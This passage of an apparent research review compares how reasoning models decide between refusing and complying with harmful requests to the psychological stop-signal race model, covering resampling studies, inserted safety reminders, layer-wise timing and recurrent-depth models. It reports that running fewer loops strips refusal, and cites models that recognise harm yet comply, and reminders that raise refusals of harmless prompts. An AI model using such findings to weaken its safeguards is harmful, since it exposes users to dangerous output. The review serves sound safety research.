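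Individual prompts give stronger evidence. For one request to R1-Llama-8B, all five answers after each reasoning text received the same score, and the scores for the five texts were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. If each answer independently had a 40% chance of complying, all five groups would be unanimous about five times in a million. On such prompts, the reasoning text clearly decides the outcome. A low spread from the start is weaker evidence that the model decided before reasoning, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, because a model could decide during the reasoning and reach the same decision every time.

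To find out when the outcome is settled, they selected prompts whose outcome varied widely between reasoning texts but hardly at all between answers that followed the same reasoning text. They sampled 32 of these prompts for each of two models. They cut a reasoning text after its first sentence, let the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times, and measured the spread of the scores. They then repeated this after the second sentence, the third and so on. In R1-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the beginning, often after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the whole text.

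One possible explanation is how the models learned to reason. R1-Llama-8B learned by imitation, whereas GPT-OSS-20B went through reinforcement learning and explicit training in how to apply safety policies. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't function as deliberation. They note that the models differ in size, so they can't attribute the contrast to training alone. The prompts also differed, because the study selected them separately for each model.

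Ri and colleagues seem to disagree with Yamaguchi and colleagues about GPT-OSS-20B, but the two groups used different methods. Ri and colleagues cut reasoning texts at 20% of their length and asked for the answer immediately, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model continue reasoning. Ri and colleagues sampled eight answers from each cut text and computed 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree, and it averaged below 0.2 in all four models, including GPT-OSS-20B. It can miss a reversal, because it is 0 both times if all eight answers are refusals at 20% and all eight are compliant when the reasoning is complete. Ri and colleagues also included many prompts whose outcome was never in much doubt.

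### The effect of the opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the effect of the first sentence directly by forcing R1-Llama-8B to begin with openings taken from its own reasoning texts, sampling 15 completions for each. For one request about fraud, two openings mentioned the same crime in similar words. The one in which the model tries to work out how a person might commit the crime led to an average score of 0.98, while the one that said someone was asking how to do it led to 0.00.

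The published examples cover six requests and suggest a pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues do not test separately. The score is at most 0.11 when the opening refers to a user or to someone asking, and usually above 0.8 when the model adopts the task as its own, although a few such openings score much lower. The difference may depend on whether the text presents the request as something to assess or as a job to do.

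Most of the openings had similar effects in R1-Qwen-7B. The two fraud openings, for example, scored 1.00 and 0.13. R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B learned from the same DeepSeek teacher, which may explain why they associate the same phrasing with the same outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the openings on the teacher, nor did they test openings from R1-Qwen-7B on R1-Llama-8B.

All of these openings begin with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that lead to refusal, so the first word alone probably doesn't determine the outcome in these models. Forcing the first word to be "Safety" can still change the outcome, because it changes which sentence the model goes on to write.

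### Whether the early and late results conflict

The same model can have one signal that drops at the first token and another that drops at the closing tokens. During the reasoning, the probe Yin and colleagues used may respond mainly to harmful subject matter, whereas Yang and colleagues' directions come from heads that help a chat model start a refusal. The probe's score could therefore stay high because the model still represents harm, even though the tendency to write "I'm sorry" fell at the start. Applying both measures to the same reasoning texts, separately for refused and answered requests, would show whether they track the same signal.

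The outcome may become predictable before either drop. Ri and colleagues could often predict it at the first token of reasoning, and in many of the prompts Yamaguchi and colleagues selected for R1-Llama-8B, it became predictable after the first sentence. The signal at the closing tokens could fall later simply because the model is about to start the answer its reasoning has prepared.

Predictability may also grow more slowly than this. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a probe on the activations after each sentence of reasoning and applied it to partial texts from s1.1-7B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of safe answers it finds with how often its predictions of a safe answer are right, rose steadily from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. F1, unlike AUROC, depends on how common safe answers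 are, so these numbers don't directly contradict those of Ri and colleagues. The probe was also trained on activations from just before each answer, so it may simply have fitted later positions better. Chan and colleagues caution that their probe may pick up a correlation rather than a cause.

An outcome can be predictable and still easy to change. On harmful requests with images, Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step and kept the safest. Even that candidate fell below their safety threshold, so without help the model was very likely to continue unsafely. When they inserted "Wait, think safely", two candidates were enough to find a safe one. Allowing such corrections only in the first one to three steps achieved most of the reduction in harmful compliance. Early correction is therefore enough in these models, but the experiment always allowed corrections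 from the first step, so the results don't establish when correction would have come too late.

Later corrections can work too. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, inserted safety reminders during the reasoning whenever the model became unusually certain of its next token at the end of a line. They call these moments "decision-locking points", but the reminders could evidently still change the decision. On JailbreakBench, they reduced the share of answers that a safety classifier judged harmful from 33% to 2% in R1-Llama-8B and from 47% to 10% in R1-Qwen-7B.

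Ri and colleagues tried the same method on other models and harder prompts. In Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell only from 86.9% to 80.8%. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it fell from 70.6% to 32.5%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 44.9%. Because the reminders can come early in the reasoning, neither study shows how late a reminder can come and still work.

The point of no return, after which new information no longer changes the response, may therefore come well after the outcome has become predictable. Resampling can't locate this point because it only measures what the model does without intervention. An experiment would have to insert the same reminder at successively later positions, up to and including the closing tokens, in reasoning texts that normally end in compliance, and compare its effect with that of a neutral phrase of the same length. If the reminder stopped changing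 the response early in the reasoning, the drop at the closing tokens would come too late to decide the outcome. If it still changed the response just before those tokens, the last step could matter even in a model whose first sentence usually predicts the answer.

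## The stop-signal task and the race model of stopping

Inserting the same reminder at later and later points in a response would closely resemble the stop-signal task, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people can cancel an action. Using an early version of the task in 1948, Vince found that participants could not hold back a response if the signal to stop came more than 50 milliseconds after the signal to respond (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018, *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*). Logan and Cowan proposed the standard theory of the task in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (1984). They described stopping as a race between a process that produces a response and a process that cancels it, and they meant the theory to cover thoughts as well as movements. An outside signal or an error in the person's own performance can start the cancelling process.

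### The task, trial by trial

In a typical stop-signal task, an arrow appears on a screen and the participant presses the left or right key to match it, as fast as possible. On about a quarter of trials, the arrow is followed by a stop signal, such as a tone or a cross that replaces the arrow, which means the participant should not press either key. Most people can stop if the signal comes soon after the arrow, but not if it comes just before the finger moves.

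The time between the arrow and the stop signal is the stop-signal delay. Some experiments use a fixed set of delays in random order. Others adjust the delay after each stop trial, and *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends this method for most purposes. The delay usually increases by 50 ms after a successful stop, which makes stopping harder, and decreases by 50 ms after a failure. It settles around the point where the participant fails to stop about half the time.

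Participants who expect a stop signal tend to slow down on every trial. They then stop more often, but only because they respond more slowly. Experimenters therefore keep stop signals rare and tell participants not to wait for them. The general shift towards refusal after safety phrases or fine-tuning on STAR-1 may be a similar effect.

### The race

In Logan and Cowan's model, the arrow starts the go process and the stop signal starts the stop process. The response escapes, meaning that the participant presses the key despite the stop signal, when

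T < D + S

where T is the time the go process takes, D is the stop-signal delay and S is the stop-signal reaction time, the time the stop process takes. A successful stop produces no response, so nobody can observe S directly.

Suppose that go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and that stopping always takes 200 ms. With a delay of 200 ms, the stop process finishes 400 ms after the arrow appears. That is one standard deviation below the mean go time, and 16% of go times are shorter, so 16% of responses escape. Their average time is

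500 − 100 × φ(z)/Φ(z)

where z is the distance of the cut-off from the mean in standard deviations (here −1), φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area to its left. This gives 500 − 100 × 0.242/0.159, or about 348 ms. The other delays work the same way.

| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes at | Responses that escape | Mean time of escaped responses |
|---|---|---|---|
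| 200 ms | 400 ms | 16% | 348 ms |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% | 420 ms |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% | 471 ms |

The race produces two patterns in the data. Responses escape more often as the delay before the stop signal grows, and escaped responses are faster on average than ordinary ones because the stop process cancels the slow ones. This speed difference shrinks at long delays, when nearly every response escapes and the average approaches the ordinary 500 ms.

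Large datasets usually show the second signature. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* reports results for 8,464 participants in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study. Their escaped responses took 456 ms on average, compared with 543 ms for their ordinary responses. For 6.2% of participants, the escaped responses were slower than the ordinary ones. Some of these reversals may be noise in individual averages, but a true reversal would contradict the race model.

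A high escape rate can result from fast responses as well as slow stopping. If the mean go time in the example were 400 ms instead of 500 ms, 84% of responses would escape at a delay of 300 ms, although stopping would still take 200 ms. Similarly, if one language model has a higher harmful compliance rate than another, its refusal process might be slower or weaker, or its tendency to comply might be faster or stronger, and the rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

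The full model also lets the stopping time vary from trial to trial. If the escape rate is plotted against the delay and treated as a cumulative distribution, then

mean of the curve = mean go time − mean stopping time

variance of the curve = variance of go times + variance of stopping times

In the example, the mean is 500 − 200 = 300 ms, and half the responses escape at that delay. If the stopping time had a standard deviation of 50 ms, the curve would be flatter, with about 19% of responses escaping at 200 ms and 81% at 400 ms.

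The model depends only on the finishing times of the go and stop processes, so it applies to many kinds of response. It does not explain how the stop process cancels a response. Later work has proposed explanations, including the interactive race model in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain* (Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues, 2007).

### Estimating the stopping time

The integration method is the most common way to estimate S with fixed delays. It finds the go time at which the fraction of faster ordinary responses equals the escape rate, then subtracts the delay. In the example, 16% of responses escape at a delay of 200 ms, and 16% of ordinary responses are faster than 400 ms, so the stopping time is 400 − 200 = 200 ms. The other two delays give the same stopping time.

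With real data, the experimenter ranks the go times, counting trials on which the participant failed to respond to the arrow as the longest possible go time. Verbruggen and colleagues give the example of a participant with 200 go trials who responds on 45% of stop trials. Since 45% of 200 is 90, the stop process finishes at about the 90th fastest go time. If that time were 480 ms and the average delay were 270 ms, the estimated stopping time would be 210 ms.

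Estimates of stopping time from real data often get shorter as the stop-signal delay gets longer. Matzke and colleagues explain that this does not necessarily contradict the race model, because the estimation method treats stopping time as constant when it varies. At long delays, only unusually fast stop processes finish in time, and they lower the estimate.

Verbruggen and colleagues recommend at least 50 stop trials per person when comparing groups. They advise against estimating a stopping time if the escape rate is below 25% or above 75%, or if escaped responses are slower on average than ordinary ones. A similar study of refusal would probably need requests or delays that bring harmful compliance near 50%. Many reported compliance rates for reasoning models are much lower or higher.

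### Two independence assumptions

The integration method uses go times from ordinary trials in place of those on stop trials, many of which never produce a response. This is valid only under context independence, which means that the stop signal does not change the distribution of go times:

P(T < t | stop signal) = P(T < t | no stop signal)

A tone that distracted participants from the arrow and slowed the go process would violate this assumption.

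Stochastic independence is about variation from one trial to the next. It means that knowing the go time on a trial says nothing about the stopping time on that trial, so for any times t and s

P(T < t and S < s) = P(T < t) × P(S < s)

If a participant's attention drifted on some trials, slowing both processes, this would violate stochastic independence. Context independence could still hold, because attention might drift just as often on trials without a stop signal.

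Language models might well violate both assumptions. A safety reminder stays in the text, so it could alter the steps that produce compliance as well as start a refusal. The tendencies to refuse and to comply also develop in the same residual stream. Researchers can run the same partial text with and without the reminder, so they could check context independence more directly than they can with people.

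### Trigger failures

Sometimes the stop process never starts. A participant may miss the tone, or hear it and not react to it as a signal to stop. On these trials, called trigger failures, the go process has no competitor and the response always escapes. If trigger failures occur with probability p at every delay, then

P(escape) = p + (1 − p) × P(escape when the stop process starts)

The table adds a 10% trigger failure rate to the earlier example. The stop process still takes 200 ms whenever it starts, and the last column gives the stopping time the integration method would estimate.

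| Stop-signal delay | Responses that escape | Mean time of escaped responses | Estimated stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 24% | 410 ms | 230 ms |
| 300 ms | 55% | 435 ms | 213 ms |
| 400 ms | 86% | 475 ms | 207 ms |

The extra escapes make the method overestimate how long stopping takes, and the error is largest at the shortest delay, where few responses would otherwise escape. The escaped responses also become slower on average, because those that follow a trigger failure are ordinary responses. At very short delays, the escape rate levels off near the trigger failure rate instead of falling to zero.

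In principle, one could read the trigger failure rate from that floor. But Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016) point out in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures* that this takes a very large number of trials at short delays, and experiments that adjust the delay produce few of them. They instead fit a model that estimates the trigger failure rate and the distribution of stopping times together. They reanalysed two published datasets this way and found trigger failures on about 8 to 9% of stop trials.

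Correcting for trigger failures can change what researchers conclude about a group of people. People with schizophrenia have longer estimated stopping times, which earlier research attributed to a deficit in inhibition. *Failures of cognitive control or attention* reanalysed two datasets and found that the difference came partly from trigger failures and partly from a slower start to inhibition. It concludes that the problem was attention rather than the inhibitory process itself. *Reliability of triggering the stop process* found that trigger failures were strongly associated with activity in the brain's stopping network, but found little evidence that stopping time was.

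The rate of trigger failures also depends on the task. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* cites estimates of 4 to 18% for the usual button-press version, but found about 1% in its own task, which tracked movements, and most participants had none.

If harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in a language model, the model could represent the harm without ever starting the activity that produces a refusal. This trigger failure would look different from a refusal signal that rises and then loses to compliance. However, a probe that mainly detects harmful subject matter would give a high score in both cases.

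### Evidence that going and stopping interact

Researchers have found violations of the independent race model mainly when the stop signal comes very soon after the go signal. The largest survey, *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett, Jones and colleagues, 2021), covers 675 people, 25 experimental conditions and more than 860,000 trials.

Bissett and colleagues compared each escaped response with the ordinary response on the trial just before it, so that gradual slowing over a session would not affect the result. The independent model predicts that escaped responses will be especially fast at short delays. At delays under 200 ms, they were instead slower on average than ordinary responses. This happened with visual and auditory stop signals, and with eye movements and key presses. Trigger failures can't explain this result, because they can make escaped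 responses as slow as ordinary ones but not slower.

The pooled analysis was significant, but only six of the 25 conditions had a statistically significant violation at a short delay when tested individually. Short delays also produce few escapes, so the average times of those escapes are uncertain. The problem still affects many trials, because delays of 200 ms or less made up about half of all stop trials. When Bissett and colleagues excluded delays under 200 ms, the estimated stopping time became shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions.

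Bissett and colleagues considered two kinds of explanation. Short delays might be special, for example because the brain merges the two signals or has too little capacity to process both at once. Alternatively, inhibition might vary in strength at every delay, and a weak stop process might slow a response without cancelling it, which it would have more time to do at short delays. The second explanation is more serious for the standard model because excluding short delays would not solve the problem. They describe their simulations of both kinds as preliminary.

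Gulberti, Arndt and Colonius (2014), in *Stopping eyes and hands*, tested the model more intensively in six people, with over 6,000 trials each. A dot jumped to the left or right, and the participants had to move their eyes to it, raise a hand, or do both, unless they heard a stop signal. When the task involved only eye movements, three of them were significantly slower on trials where they failed to stop than on trials without a stop signal. One took 256 ms when failing to stop and 238 ms when there was no signal. When the stop signal came earliest, five of the six were slower.

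Hand movements fitted the model better, averaging 325 ms when they escaped and 341 ms on ordinary trials. The model also predicts that escaped responses take longer as the delay increases, but this did not always happen, even for hand movements. Escaped eye movements also covered a slightly shorter distance than ordinary ones, 17.8 degrees against 18.9, which fits the idea that a failed attempt to stop can still weaken the response. In a language model, a similar result might be a harmful answer that includes a warning or leaves out some details, which a count of harmful and harmless answers would not capture.

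Other studies have found little or no violation. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* ran four checks, including that of Bissett and colleagues, and found no evidence against context independence. It suggests that this may be because its go task was simple. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026) asked participants to compare numbers. With the easiest comparisons, escaped responses were clearly faster than ordinary ones (483 ms against 545 ms). With the hardest, the difference was smaller (550 ms against 571 ms) and not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than a reversal, but it suggests that the standard model may be less reliable when the choice is difficult.

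*Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can keep context independence, drop stochastic independence and still produce the violations. Slow escapes therefore do not necessarily mean that the stop signal changed the go process. The model uses a copula, a function that sets how two quantities vary together without changing the distribution of either.

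Suppose, for example, that a participant is attentive on half the trials, with a go time of 400 ms and a stopping time of 150 ms. On the other half, attention drifts, and the times are 600 ms and 500 ms. The average go time is 500 ms. At a delay of 150 ms, the stop process finishes after 300 ms on attentive trials and cancels the response. On the other trials it would finish after 650 ms, which is too late. Every escaped response therefore takes 600 ms, longer than the average response without a stop signal, even though the stop signal never affects the go process. At a delay of 300 ms, all the responses escape and their average is 500 ms, so the violation disappears.

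Colonius and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept and leave fitting such models to data for later. They add that it is hard to tell which kind of independence has failed without more information. Slow escapes are therefore good evidence against the fully independent race, but not against every kind of race. Finding that harmful answers took longer to develop than ordinary answers would not be enough to rule out a race between refusal and compliance.

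### Which task refusal resembles

The stop-signal task has three close relatives, which differ from it in when the cue arrives and in what the participant should do.

| Task | When the cue arrives | Correct behaviour | Closest case in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-signal | After the go signal | Do nothing | A reason to refuse appears after the answer has begun |
| Go/no-go | At the start | Do nothing | A plainly harmful request |
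| Stop-change | After the go signal | Switch to another response | The model breaks off an answer and refuses |
| Antisaccade | At the start | Override a reflex with another action | A harmful request that the model is inclined to answer |

In a go/no-go task, a participant might press a key for the letter O and do nothing for the letter X. Verbruggen and Logan (2015) explain in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* that this can still be a race, in which the X starts the stop process. But the delay never varies, so the main result is a single escape rate, and the usual method can't estimate the stopping time. A plainly harmful request is similar because the reason to refuse is there before the model writes anything. This holds even when the harmful words come at the end of a long prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt before it generates its first token.

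A model that refuses still has to respond, whereas a participant in a go/no-go task simply withholds the response. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" competes with "Sure" for the same position in the text. In this respect, refusal is more like the stop-change task, where participants might have to abandon their response to a digit and instead press a key for the location of a coloured shape. Researchers can observe when the new response occurs, just as they can observe where a refusal begins.

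Experiments with stop-change tasks suggest that people first cancel the old response and then prepare the new one. In one study that Verbruggen and Logan describe, delaying the information about which new response to make hardly changed how often participants stopped. A language model, however, might not need to cancel compliance before it refuses, because raising the logit of a refusal word is enough to make that word more likely.

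Verbruggen and Logan also tested what happens when people have to decide whether a signal calls for stopping. In four experiments, 192 participants had to switch responses after one kind of signal and ignore the others. The relevant signal stayed the same throughout for some participants and changed every trial or every four trials for others. Going and stopping interfered with each other strongly, especially when the relevant signal kept changing. Verbruggen and Logan conclude that the decision to stop shares limited processing capacity with the go task. Refusal also involves judging whether a request is harmful, so an independent race model may fit borderline requests particularly poorly.

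The antisaccade task may be the best match for harmful requests that a model strongly tends to answer. A mark appears on one side of a screen, and the participant must look to the opposite side. People tend to look at the mark by reflex, so they have to suppress that movement and make a different one. Participants who look at the mark by mistake often correct themselves with a second eye movement, much like a model that begins to comply and then refuses.

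Aponte, Schöbi and colleagues (2017) modelled this task in *The Stochastic Early Reaction, Inhibition, and late Action (SERIA) model for antisaccades*. A fast early process races against an inhibitory process and a slower late process. If the early process finishes first, it produces a quick response. If the inhibitory process finishes before the early one, it cancels the early response, and the outcome depends on the late process. A separate decision then determines which way the eyes move, so even a slow, controlled response can go towards the mark. This model explained the data better than one in which every late response went the correct way.

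A similar distinction could be useful for harmful compliance. Some harmful answers might be habitual and come too quickly for refusal to have any effect. Others might come after the model has stopped its first impulse and then decided to comply. Mao and colleagues found cases in which a model recognised the harm but decided to add a warning and answer anyway, and these look more like the second kind. Better inhibition of the first impulse would not prevent those answers. But this is only an analogy, since the model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

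The plain stop-signal task fits refusal only when the reason to refuse arrives late. A reasoning model might infer the purpose of an ambiguous request only after several paragraphs, or an agent might read a web page showing that its task would harm someone. In Logan and Cowan's theory, an internal event of this kind can start the stop process. In natural cases, though, the researcher does not control the delay, and requests whose harm becomes clear late probably differ in other ways from those whose harm is obvious at once. The reminders that Kim and colleagues inserted are closer to a stop signal, but their timing depended on the model's certainty. A delayed-cue experiment would have to set the timing independently of that certainty.

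For ordinary harmful requests, the delay is effectively zero, and we can't tell slow stopping from trigger failures by the harmful compliance rate alone. Suppose a model's tendency to comply had the same go times as in the example, and the model answered 32% of harmful requests. That rate could come from a stop process that always started but took about 453 ms, or from one that took 200 ms but failed to start about 32% of the time. The escaped responses would take about 388 ms on average in the first case and about 500 ms, like ordinary responses, in the second. Telling the two apart would require measuring how long compliance takes to develop inside the model.

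## What counts as time inside a language model

An ordinary language model runs through the same layers for every token it writes, so a difficult choice between refusing and complying takes about as long as an obvious one. Elapsed time is therefore little help in measuring how long compliance takes to develop, and a race model needs another measure. Three candidates are the layers that a token passes through, the tokens in a response, and, in diffusion language models, the repeated passes over a whole response.

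### Layers as time

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* measures how a preference between two answers changes from layer to layer. It uses the logit lens to compare the correct answer with a particular wrong one at each layer ℓ:

d(ℓ) = log P(correct answer at layer ℓ) − log P(wrong answer at layer ℓ)

The "time to decision" is the first layer from which d stays at or above zero until the end. (The printed formula picks the last such layer, which would always be the final one, but the description clearly refers to the first.) If the model never favours the correct answer, its time to decision is the total number of layers.

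The "change of mind" measure uses the lowest value that d reaches, m. It is 0 if m is not negative. Otherwise it is

min(0, d at the final layer) − m

Suppose that d takes the values −1, −4, 1, −0.5 and 3 over five layers. The time to decision is 5, because d dips below zero at layer 4, and the change of mind is 0 − (−4) = 4. If d were −1 at the final layer, the model would give the wrong answer and its change of mind would be 3, but its time to decision would probably still count as 5. This would be a problem in a study of refusal, because a request that the model answered could have the same time to decision as one that it refused at the last moment.

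The study tested 18 language models from six families, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois or "fish" for the category whales belong to. Others had a wrong answer with little appeal. Models generally took more layers to settle on the correct answer when the wrong one was tempting. They also switched between answers more, except on syllogisms and on questions that set a profession's gender stereotype against the context.

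Medium-sized models shifted between answers the most, but they did so even when the wrong answer was not intuitive. A large shift therefore does not always indicate competition from an intuitive answer. All the models were base models, not trained as assistants, so these results provide no direct evidence about refusal.

The study then tested whether these layer measures predict human behaviour, such as accuracy, response times, use of the backspace key and the path of the mouse toward an answer. A baseline regression used only the model's final-layer output, including its uncertainty and its confidence in the correct answer. Adding a layer measure often improved the prediction, but many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the variance. Larger models predicted human behaviour better on syllogisms but worse on animal categories.

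A vision model allows a more precise comparison with human response times. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) showed people three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and asked them to pick the odd one out. They gave the same images to VGGT, a model trained to infer depth and camera position from several views of a scene. Its "solution layer" is the first of its 24 layers at which its choice is correct and stays correct in every later layer.

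When Bonnen and colleagues grouped trials by solution layer, the correlation between layer and average human response time was 0.80, and each extra layer corresponded to about 31 ms more response time. When they controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation was 0.16. The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging within groups removes most of the noise, and the second figure, judging by its p-value, appears to use around 1,500 separate trials. Still, a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variance. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the same trials may simply be difficult for both people and the model, without the two solving them in the same way.

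### A race between layers

The clearest case of a race inside a language model concerns word meaning. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes a prompt about a man on a fishing trip who goes to the bank, followed by a question about whether he can use a cash machine. A model may answer "yes" because it has interpreted "bank" as a financial institution.

The vector for "bank" initially carries no information about fishing, and attention adds it over several layers. During those same layers, attention also passes information from "bank" to the tokens of the question, but each layer can only use the version of "bank" that exists at that point. If most of this transfer happens before "bank" has come to mean a riverbank, the correction arrives too late. Software engineers call this a race condition, where two processes run in parallel and the result is right only if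 they finish in a particular order.

Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a model with 42 layers. They used ambiguous words, countries whose capital the prompt had just renamed, and professions with a stereotypical gender. To make the task harder, they inserted up to five irrelevant sentences. They counted an item as correct only if the model answered two opposite questions about it correctly, so a habit of saying "yes" would not help.

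Researchers could watch a word's meaning change across layers by copying its vector into a new prompt that asked the model what the word referred to. For "spring" meaning a water source, the model described a software framework at layer 0, the season at layer 6 and a natural source of water at layer 8. Irrelevant sentences delayed this process. The right meaning was also more likely to be missing from every layer when the model went on to answer wrongly, so some failures look more like an unfinished process than a lost race.

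The logit lens showed no difference between correct and incorrect answers until the middle layers. The eventual answer became identifiable around layer 20, which marks the end of what the paper calls the critical window. Blocking attention to the informative sentence, in groups of five layers, lowered accuracy in the first half of the network but hardly changed it in the second half. Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences improved accuracy, again only in the first half.

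They also took the vector for the ambiguous word from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one, so that the model could use the finished version when processing the question. This raised accuracy on ambiguous words by more than 30 percentage points, far more than adding random noise did. That figure is generous because it counts an item as solved if any combination of layers worked, and no single combination did nearly as well. Holding the inserted vector fixed over the intervening layers gave similar results, which suggests that the order of the steps matters more than the extra computation.

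The lens results also show a weakness in time to decision as a measure. Gemma-2-9B favoured "no" in the first half of its layers and "yes" for much of the second half, whatever it eventually answered, and only the size of the preference indicated the outcome. If we timed the decision by which answer was ahead, we would have counted this general shift as a decision. We could make the same error with refusal, since the deep layers of reasoning models favour "Okay" before both refusals and harmful answers.

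In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the critical window ended near layer 10. The window seems to depend on a model's total depth rather than a fixed number of layers, so 10 layers can't be treated as the same amount of time in different models.

A similar race could make a model answer a harmful request whose harm depends on how several words combine. The last token of the prompt might attend to those words before their combined meaning is available. A probe on the words could then detect the harm at a late layer, even though the information never reached the position where the answer begins. This would not explain the refusal cliff, where the signal is already present at the closing tokens or just before them.

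Writing more tokens does not automatically solve the problem, because the early layers at a later token still receive an early-layer version of "bank". But if the model writes "riverbank" in its reasoning, the resolved meaning enters at the first layer of a new token. Reasoning text can therefore carry information from late layers back to the first, which may be one way that stating a harm explicitly helps a model refuse.

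*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a related timing effect from making passages visible to a model at different moments. When a passage appeared only as the model was naming the item that the passage described, and other passages were competing for attention, the model almost never copied the right text from it. Processing the question again with the passage visible fixed this completely. Without a competing passage, the model could nearly always read the late passage without reprocessing the question. Lateness therefore seems to matter most when other passages are available.

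### Fixed depth as a deadline

In a standard accumulator model, harder choices take longer because the evidence needs more time to reach the threshold. A language model instead produces its scores after the last layer, whether or not one answer has a clear lead. This is closer to an experiment in which people must respond at a signal. If compliance leads at layer 15, later layers can still reverse that lead.

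Recurrent-depth models apply the same block of layers several times, and the user can move this deadline by choosing the number of repetitions, or loops. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested how refusal changes when a model runs fewer loops than it was trained with. The results below are for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally runs four loops.

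| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmful compliance rate | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 62.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 20.5% | 6.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 87.3% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 77.5% |

The safety figures exclude garbled answers, which made up more than half of the answers at one loop but almost none of the answers to harmful requests at two. After one loop, a probe could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four. A representation of harm therefore formed well before the model reliably refused. The larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking needed fewer loops, with a harmful compliance rate of 5.4% at two loops and 3.5% at four.

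This looks like a slow refusal process that an early deadline cuts off, but the final step that turns activations into words may instead be unable to use the refusal direction as it exists after one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, that direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.49 with the direction at full depth. When Azizi and colleagues added the full-depth direction after one loop, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 20 percentage points, and in two other models refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose by similar amounts.

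The time that refusal needs also depends on training. Azizi and colleagues studied Huginn-0125, a recurrent-depth model that normally runs 32 loops. When they safety-trained it at randomly chosen depths, its harmful compliance rate stayed at or below 4% at every depth from 1 to 32 loops. With training only at the final loop, the rate was 19.4% at four loops.

Some recurrent-depth models can determine when to stop looping, which makes them more like an accumulator with a threshold. But in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the stopping point depends little on whether a request is harmful. At its earliest-stopping setting, the model used an average of 2.44 loops for harmful requests and 2.40 for harmless ones.

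It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary models, whose layers all have different weights. When Azizi and colleagues removed 2 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, the model kept 63% of its maths performance and 89% of the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Refusal was more robust than maths, the opposite of the pattern in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. But removing layers is not quite the same as stopping early, because each layer of an ordinary model does a particular part of the computation.

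### Where chance enters

People respond at different speeds when they see the same arrow twice, and race models rely on this variation to explain why people sometimes fail to stop a response. A language model's forward pass is in principle deterministic. The same text gives the same activations and logits, so a given prompt has a single decision time rather than a distribution of times.

A model's output can vary by chance because the program samples each token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this affects refusal by giving four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature. Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. A judge model classed each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 runs.

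At a temperature of 1, the labels for 13 to 24% of requests varied with the seed. With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), 5 to 12% still did. Larsen attributes the variation under greedy decoding to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. The judge's inconsistency accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model.

Responses varied most for requests involving copyrighted text, where models may not have learned a clear rule. Many plainly harmful requests would therefore give a race model almost no variation to explain. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes removing chance from the start of a refusal by generating the opening with greedy decoding. The method keeps going if the opening matches a known refusal and otherwise switches to high-temperature sampling. Comparing it with ordinary sampling could show how many harmful answers result from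 an unlucky first few tokens.

Researchers have to vary the prompt to get a distribution of layer times. But prompts differ in how harmful they are and in how easy they are to answer, and these properties may be related. Vaguely worded requests, for example, might slow both refusal and compliance. The two times would then be correlated across prompts, violating stochastic independence, even if the two processes never interacted. Using several paraphrases of each request would reduce this problem but not remove it.

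### Tokens as time

Tokens look more like human time because a reasoning model can write more of them when a problem is hard. The model also generates the token that ends its reasoning, so the reasoning has no fixed deadline unless it reaches a length limit.

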